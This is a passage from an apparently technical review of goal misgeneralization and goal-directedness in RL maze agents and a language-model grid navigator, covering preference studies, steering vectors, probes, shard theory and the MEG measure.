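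Counting cycles would test coherence more directly. The 24 objects form 2,024 groups of three, and an agent that preferred one object of each pair at random would have cycles in about a quarter of them. Near-ties also produce some cycles by chance, so the count should be compared with the count in simulated episodes from an agent that follows the fitted scores exactly.

### Salient features and earlier goals

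Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape to find out what it valued about its goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the result depends on the particular shape. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest effect, and agents trained on black objects generalized by shape instead.

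Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The researchers compared every two-stage agent without distractors with agents whose first goal lacked the feature in question. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in these controls.

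When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because the first stage had already taught it to approach red objects, so it earned reward on the red cross without learning much about its shape. The training curves support this explanation. Reward usually fell when the goal changed and then recovered, but sometimes it did not fall, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Brown and Young compare the effect to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that already predicts food from one cue learns little about a second cue presented with it.

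The order of the goals matters when they share a feature. For instance, the cross shape often had a much lower value when the cross was the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young found no strong order effect when the goals shared no features. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

### Why shape beat colour this time

Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in their maze, where the agent usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Brown and Young attribute their own result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks and cite earlier work on image recognition. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and Santoro (2017) found that networks trained on photographs tended to group objects by shape rather than colour.

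However, convolution alone cannot explain this. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on simple coloured shapes whose colour, shape, size and angle predicted the correct label equally well. A convolutional network and two other types of network all relied mostly on colour, consistently across ten training runs. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour the cue with the simplest description.

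How simple a shape is to detect depends on how it appears in the image. In Brown and Young's mazes, every object fills a 16×16-pixel square at a fixed size and angle. Their network's first layer moves across the image in steps of 4 pixels, so every square lines up with those steps in the same way, and a cross produces nearly the same signal wherever it is. In the images used by Scimeca and colleagues, shapes could appear at many more positions and varied in size and angle, so a fixed template would often miss them. The images in the original yellow-line experiment were so small that objects often disappeared.

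Even with legible shapes, most agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5×5 maze still chose the yellow gem, largely because of the colour channels they used.

Colour channels might also help explain Brown and Young's result. The empty squares in their mazes cannot be black, because a black object would be invisible. If they are white, red, blue and black objects all look equally dark in the green channel. An agent that relied on this channel could tell the trained objects apart only by shape, and would seem to ignore colour. It would also be unable to detect green objects against white, so its results with them could test this explanation. Other differences, such as the network design and the choice of shapes, could also matter. Training the same network on both sets of objects and both backgrounds would separate these possibilities.

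Research on image classifiers gives another reason for caution. A common test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and records which object the network names. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that one cue is often much harder to recognize than the other, so the result may reflect the picture rather than the network's preference. The paper also points out that the usual ratio does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of cases and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%. Scores measured against "neither" avoid the second problem, because an agent that seldom reaches any object scores low on all of them.

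A network can also follow one cue in a conflict while depending more on another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time rather than putting cues in conflict. A standard image network of a kind that earlier conflict tests had labelled texture-biased kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape. The equivalent test for a maze agent trained on a red cross would place a green cross alone in some mazes and a red circle alone in others, then compare how often the agent reached each.

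### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of objects it trained on. Instead of simulating the network's 4.8 million parameters, it simulates ten hidden numbers, or weights, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest, w is the list of weights, and S is the saliency matrix, which determines how strongly each feature affects learning and choice. Off-diagonal entries in S let training on one feature change the value of another.

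The simulated training raises the probability of choosing the goal, plus a bonus for remaining somewhat random. The bonus stops the goal's value from growing forever, and the value settles at a fixed target, T. If there is no distractor, the weights after training are

w_new = w + [(T − φ · Sw) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of T. The update is a projection, the smallest change to the weights that brings the goal's value to T.

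Suppose saliency is 1 for every colour and 2 for every shape, the off-diagonal entries are zero, all weights start at 0, and T is 5. For a red cross, Sᵀφ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, so its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The shortfall is also 5, so the weights become 1 for red and 2 for cross. Multiplying by saliency again gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4.

A blue cross is therefore worth 4 and a red ring 1. When the agent reaches one of them, it chooses the blue cross with probability

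1 / (1 + e^(−(4 − 1))) ≈ 0.95

Saliency affects both learning and choice, so doubling it for shape makes shape count four times as much as colour. Brown and Young's fitted matrix and starting weights give about 87% for the same pair.

The second stage of training starts with the weights from the first. Suppose the agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross. After the first stage, red is worth 1 and diamond 4. The red cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so the shortfall is 4 instead of 5, and the second update is 0.8 times as large as a new agent's. It adds 0.8 to the value of red and 3.2 to that of cross.

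| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

This small example reproduces the main findings about training history. The first goal keeps its value, the shared feature gains value, and the new shape gains less than it would have alone. Reversing the order changes the probability of choosing a blue diamond over a blue cross from 69% to 31%. When the goals share no feature, as in the last row, the order makes no difference.

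### How well the model predicts

The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
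| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting separate Elo-type scores for every agent and object would reduce the error on all agents to 0.092, the lowest possible for a Boltzmann-rational model. The shared model achieves nearly 80% of the possible reduction in error from equal guessing, without fitting separate scores for any agent. Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages barely changes them in the full fit. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the overall variation.

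The model's accuracy at identifying the preferred object depends on which pairs are scored. It was 87.71% with the "neither" outcome included and 79.03% without it. Removing "neither" cannot change which object the agent reached more often, so the difference must come from the rule that excludes near-ties. If an agent reaches one object in 6 of 100 episodes and the other in 4, the gap is 2 percentage points across all episodes, but 20 points across the ten in which it reached an object. Excluding "neither" therefore keeps more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, and the observed preference in these pairs may be due to chance.

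### Seeds, distances and outcomes

Brown and Young trained each agent with one random seed. They argue that the many combinations of objects partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of agents. The argument is less convincing for one-stage training without distractors, where they trained one agent per object, so each shape's average comes from three agents and each colour's from four. Ritter and colleagues found that shape bias varied greatly between seeds, and even during a single training run, while overall performance stayed nearly the same. Training ten agents on each of the 12 objects would show how stable the ranking of features is, and would take 120 runs, fewer than the study already used.

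All the agents had the same network design, learning algorithm and kind of maze. The model calculates an object's value by adding its colour and shape values, so it cannot represent an agent that values red crosses highly but gives red rings, blue crosses and blue rings the same low value.

The study records only outcomes, so it cannot separate the agent's first choice of direction from its success in reaching the object. Brown and Young place objects and agents on random open squares, and their appendix on the mazes does not mention balancing the distances to the two objects. Random placement should not favour either object on average, but it can make a firm preference look weak. Suppose the blue ring is at least four steps nearer than the red cross in a quarter of mazes, and an agent always takes the red cross in the rest and the blue ring in that quarter. It reaches the red cross first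 in 75% of episodes, as does an agent that ignores distance and chooses the red cross with probability 0.75.

An experimenter could separate preference from distance by swapping the two objects between runs and including the difference in step distance when fitting the scores. Accidental captures would still narrow the gaps between scores, as they did in the 5×5 maze. If they occur in 10% of episodes, even an absolute preference gives a lead of only about 380 points.

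## Telling a goal from a belief or a habit

An agent that seldom reaches an object may see it but not pursue it, fail to see it, or have a wrong internal map of the object's location. It may also be following a habit unrelated to the object, such as turning right at junctions. Behaviour alone is often consistent with all of these explanations, so researchers also look for evidence inside the network.

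### The cheese-tracking channels

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the 5×5 network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations, laid out roughly like the maze. The team moved the cheese, inspected the grids by eye, and found 11 channels where the pattern moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the positive values appear where the cheese is.

A channel could track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so the team overwrote the 11 channels with values from other mazes. The policy's choice at the fork changed far more often when the other maze had its cheese in a different place. In the published examples, the mouse went to the other maze's cheese location if it was near the top right and ignored it if it was far away, much as it treats real cheese.

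The researchers then changed a single activation. They picked a target square, found the matching point in channel 55 and set it to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but some targets did not work. To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted every square of 100 mazes in turn. The mouse was less likely to go to targets further from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing channel 55 alone, but putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese besides these 11 channels.

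### Two steering vectors

Mini and colleagues made the "cheese vector" by recording the layer's activations with the mouse on the start square and the cheese in the maze, then subtracting the activations with the cheese removed. Subtracting this vector from the layer's activations at every step of a run almost stopped the policy from turning towards the cheese at forks, but adding it had no effect.

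The team thinks subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese from the network. In two example mazes, the edited policy behaved like the original policy with no cheese, although in a third it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. An edit that reduced the network's pursuit of cheese in general should work wherever the cheese is, so this limit supports the team's explanation. That explanation may also account for why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects cheese at that location.

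A reader of the team's first write-up similarly argued that subtracting the cheese from the input picture would erase it, and that the same should hold in later layers while the network is still decoding the picture. The reader expected the subtraction to stop working at the layer where the network starts planning its moves. Repeating the subtraction at each layer would test this.

For the "top-right vector", the team opened a path to a higher square in the top right of a maze, recorded the activations and subtracted those for the original maze. (The formula in the main text reverses the order, but the appendix gives the order described here, which fits the result better.) Adding the vector made the policy more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the policy less likely to do so. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects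 of both changes.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority, and that the top-right vector raises it. However, the vector comes from a change in the maze's layout, so it could instead signal that an open path leads further up, which is closer to a belief about the maze than to a goal.

### Location or motivation?

Another reader questioned why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about where the cheese is, and channel 55 could simply encode that belief.

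The team replied that several channels encode the cheese's location, and that each seems to trigger a computation that favours the cheese under slightly different conditions. They also replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the agent towards a target, and that this part includes the location signal. On this view, any motivation consists of simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation by itself.

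The objector accepted that motivations must reduce to simple operations but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent with more complicated plans, and the team agreed.

The second reply settles how the team uses the word "motivation" but doesn't show what the channels do. The experiments best fit the view that the channels carry a location signal. After an edit, the policy still ignored some distant targets, so something else in the network must determine how strongly a location influences the policy. The first reply is testable, because if the channels matter under different conditions, overwriting them one at a time should change the log-odds at different kinds of fork. An edit would be better evidence of a motivation if it lowered the cheese share by a similar amount wherever the cheese was and left the location signal intact.

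### Channels that favour one direction

The student project on the same network looked for signals much closer to the output, in the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so the route to the cheese started up in one and right in the other. The activations in channel 121 differed strongly between the two mazes. In mazes like those in training, a high total activation in this channel meant the route to the cheese almost certainly went up. Channel 73 worked the same way for right.

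The link with the cheese weakened when the cheese was outside the training region. In 1,000 large mazes of this kind with a high total in channel 121, the mouse still went up 95% of the time but usually missed the cheese. A habit would produce this pattern. However, any signal so close to the output will match the chosen action, whatever caused that action, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself.

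An intervention gives better evidence. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, modifying channel 121 raised the capture rate from 40% to 52%, a difference well beyond chance. The channel therefore helps steer the mouse away from the cheese. This could reflect a habit of going up or a preference for the top-right corner, because the mouse often reaches that corner by going up. Forks where the route to the top-right corner starts downwards would help distinguish the two. The channel's signal should be weak at those forks if it represents the corner, but persist if it reflects a general tendency to go up.

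### The CoinRun critic

One output of the CoinRun network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues found this using 950 images from different stages of levels. They also calculated which parts of the image the estimate was most sensitive to, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

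The critic's estimate is closer to a belief than to a goal, because it predicts reward, and reward came at the end of the level during training. The critic also plays no part in choosing actions after training. In the passable-wall test, the actor went straight past the place the critic valued most, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

The result also doesn't show whether the network fails to detect the coin or detects it but gives it no weight. A probe, a small model trained to read information from another network's activations, could help. If a probe could locate the coin on new levels, the network would have the information, and a failure to detect the coin would not explain why it doesn't affect the critic's output.

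### Maps decoded from a language model

Arghal and colleagues trained probes of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated grids drawn in text. They recorded its activations just before it started reasoning about a move. The probe took these activations and a square's coordinates, and classified the square as wall, open, agent, goal or outside the grid. They then combined the predictions for every square into a map.

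The probe was right for about 70% of squares. A simpler linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was right for at most 39%. The maps were blurred around the important squares. The probe labelled the true goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. In a conference poster, Arghal and colleagues report that only 7% to 30% of the squares labelled as the goal were the goal. The square the probe rated most likely to be the goal was still less than two steps from the true one on average.

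Arghal and colleagues then checked the agent's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the agent's errors came from a poor map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The 57.9% should be compared with a chance baseline, because a wrong move can happen to be optimal on a faulty map. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal, so about half of the wrong moves would be optimal on a map unrelated to the real grid. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal, so the share would be about a quarter.

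| Type of grid | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map | Rough share expected from an unrelated map |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly open (wall density 0.2) | 88.4% | 50% |
| Maze without loops (wall density 1.0) | 37.4% | 25% |

The decoded maps beat these rough baselines, but by much less in the mazes, where the agent made the most errors. Swapping the decoded maps between grids of the same size and density would give a proper baseline.

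The researchers also tried keeping the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for the agent and the goal. The maps then accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. Some of this increase is automatic, because each extra position adds another way for a move to count as optimal.

Decoding an accurate map would not prove that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, the team replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. The agent's choices did not change when the team replaced one layer at a time at the points in the text where the probes had decoded the map. The action probabilities changed only when the team replaced all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the action. The evidence that the agent acts on these maps is therefore weaker than the evidence for channel 55, where changing a single number redirected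 the mouse.

Another probe tested whether the activations contained a plan by predicting the agent's next ten moves together. From activations recorded before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because routes often continue in a straight line. From activations recorded after reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but worse at predicting five or more. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations from the overall layout towards the next action.

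### What attracted the agent to the key

The same agent picked up a useless key 17% of the time in one test and 67.3% of the time when the key lay on one of two equally short paths. These rates also need baselines. Comparing the 67.3% with 50%, as above, assumes that the agent would take each path equally often without a key, but it might favour one, for instance because of the direction of the first move.

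The matching grid without the key could have measured this, but the researchers do not report how often the agent took each path in that grid. The published percentages fit either 49 or 98 runs, so the 67.3% has a margin of error of 9 to 13 percentage points. If the agent took the same path 60% of the time without the key, the 67.3% would be weak evidence that the key attracted it.

Arghal and colleagues checked for sensitivity to layout by reflecting, rotating and transposing 300 ordinary grids, and by swapping the start with the goal. They found no significant difference in performance. But an agent can favour one of two equally short paths without performing worse, so this check doesn't provide the missing baseline.

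The right baseline for the 17% is how often the agent would step on the same square if no key were there. That rate is probably low if the key was away from the shortest route, because nearly all the agent's moves were optimal.

If the key does attract the agent, the reason could still be a goal, a belief or a habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since collecting keys usually brings progress in games. But the prompt also explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may have believed that it would need the key. Removing doors from the prompt would test this. Or the agent may approach any marked square, which replacing the key with a meaningless symbol would test.

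### One utility function or several drives

The maze network may not have anything as simple as a goal. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that follows one chooses the actions with the highest expected total. The simplest such agent that might describe the 5×5 network is the one with stable priorities described earlier, which assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts each by its distance in steps.

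Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who supervised the maze project, argue that this function does not fit. An agent that followed it would respond only to step distances, so it should behave almost identically in two mazes that differ only in straight-line distances. Their regression suggests that the network responds to straight-line distances, most clearly to the distance from the cheese to the corner.

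Grietzer and Turner prefer an explanation from shard theory, which describes an agent as a coalition of drives, or "shards". Each drive has more influence in situations like those where it earned reward. In training, moving towards the cheese earned reward when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. The drive towards cheese should therefore weaken as either distance grows, which matches the regression. They also suspect that the network's priorities change as the mouse moves, which a fixed utility function would not allow. Even if the priorities are stable, they think a utility function that fits the behaviour would need a strange mixture of distances, and that separate drives would describe the behaviour more simply.

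They concede that a simple utility function might still work. In their example, the agent gets more value each turn the closer it is to the corner, plus a constant bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

Suppose each turn is worth 1/d, where d is the distance from the corner. Ten turns spent 5 squares from the corner are worth 2, while ten turns spent 20 squares away are worth 0.5. The agent therefore gives up more value when it fetches cheese far from the corner, and more still when the walk is longer. This explains both effects that Grietzer and Turner are confident about. The straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese plays no direct role, but they are least sure of that effect. They doubt that such a function would predict the network's choices well, but agree that it deserves a proper test.

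In the comments on the post, one reader predicted that even a slight improvement in training would produce a "pure cheese-finder". The reader suggested also putting cheese in the bottom-right corner, or using 25 fixed squares scattered around the maze. Turner expected that many slight changes would not be enough. He pointed out that even the agent trained with a 15×15 cheese region, which covers many mazes entirely, sometimes went to the top right. But he thought the scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

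They also disagreed about DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The commenter would have bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, while Turner said he would be somewhat surprised if it did.

Later experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues support the commenter's view that training data is important. Their agents learned to seek cheese once enough training levels placed it away from the corner. But this does not show that a utility function describes the 5×5 network better. As the commenter noted, the distance effects matter only when an agent sometimes misses the cheese. When an agent nearly always reaches it, both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

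### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that walks to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A more detailed description is always possible, and they see no general way to decide which description is right.

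They also argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They acknowledge that their choice of classifier might explain this. The result is also only weak evidence about activations, from which other researchers have read locations.

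Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show how well a formal model fits a system rather than revealing a property of the system itself. They accept that the measures can still be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear.

A measure of how well a goal fits a policy's behavior can be objective once the researcher has specified the goal, the possible actions and the set of mazes. Anyone who tests the same policy in the same way should then get the same number. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

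For a single decision with k possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln P(action | goal, β) − ln(1/k)]

P is the probability that an agent pursuing the goal with competence β would take the action. β has the same role as 1/λ in the likelihood methods described earlier. E is the average over the actions the real policy takes. For a longer task, the score is the sum over all decisions.

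In their example, a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is therefore 80%, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. A researcher therefore has to report the sign of β with the score to distinguish the two mice.

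MEG partly answers the objection about detail, because its scores can show which of two descriptions of a goal fits better when they predict different behaviour. For example, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area in a small grid world from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the full area fell, because more policies could now do well by accident. But the policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal still predicted it well. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every maze tested, the scores cannot separate them, and the researcher needs a maze where the predictions differ.

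The score could also help settle the dispute about drives. The policy described earlier, with a cheese share of 0.98 in half the mazes and 0.02 in the other half, scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese. A hypothesis that correctly states which target the policy favours in each maze would score about 0.60. A more flexible hypothesis can fit past behaviour more easily, so a fair test compares the scores on mazes that were not used to choose either hypothesis.

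Rajcic and Søgaard also object that in a maze with no cheese, every policy scores 0 for reaching it, so all policies appear equally directed at the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a zero means only that the maze provides no evidence, not that the agent lacks the goal.

A policy's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. If the researcher leaves out what the agent is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also applies only to the situations tested.

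MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply the measure to goals defined by a network's internal activations. In the maze network, one such goal would be to reach the place marked in channel 55. After an edit that redirects the mouse, the score for the real cheese should fall while the score for the marked place stays high.
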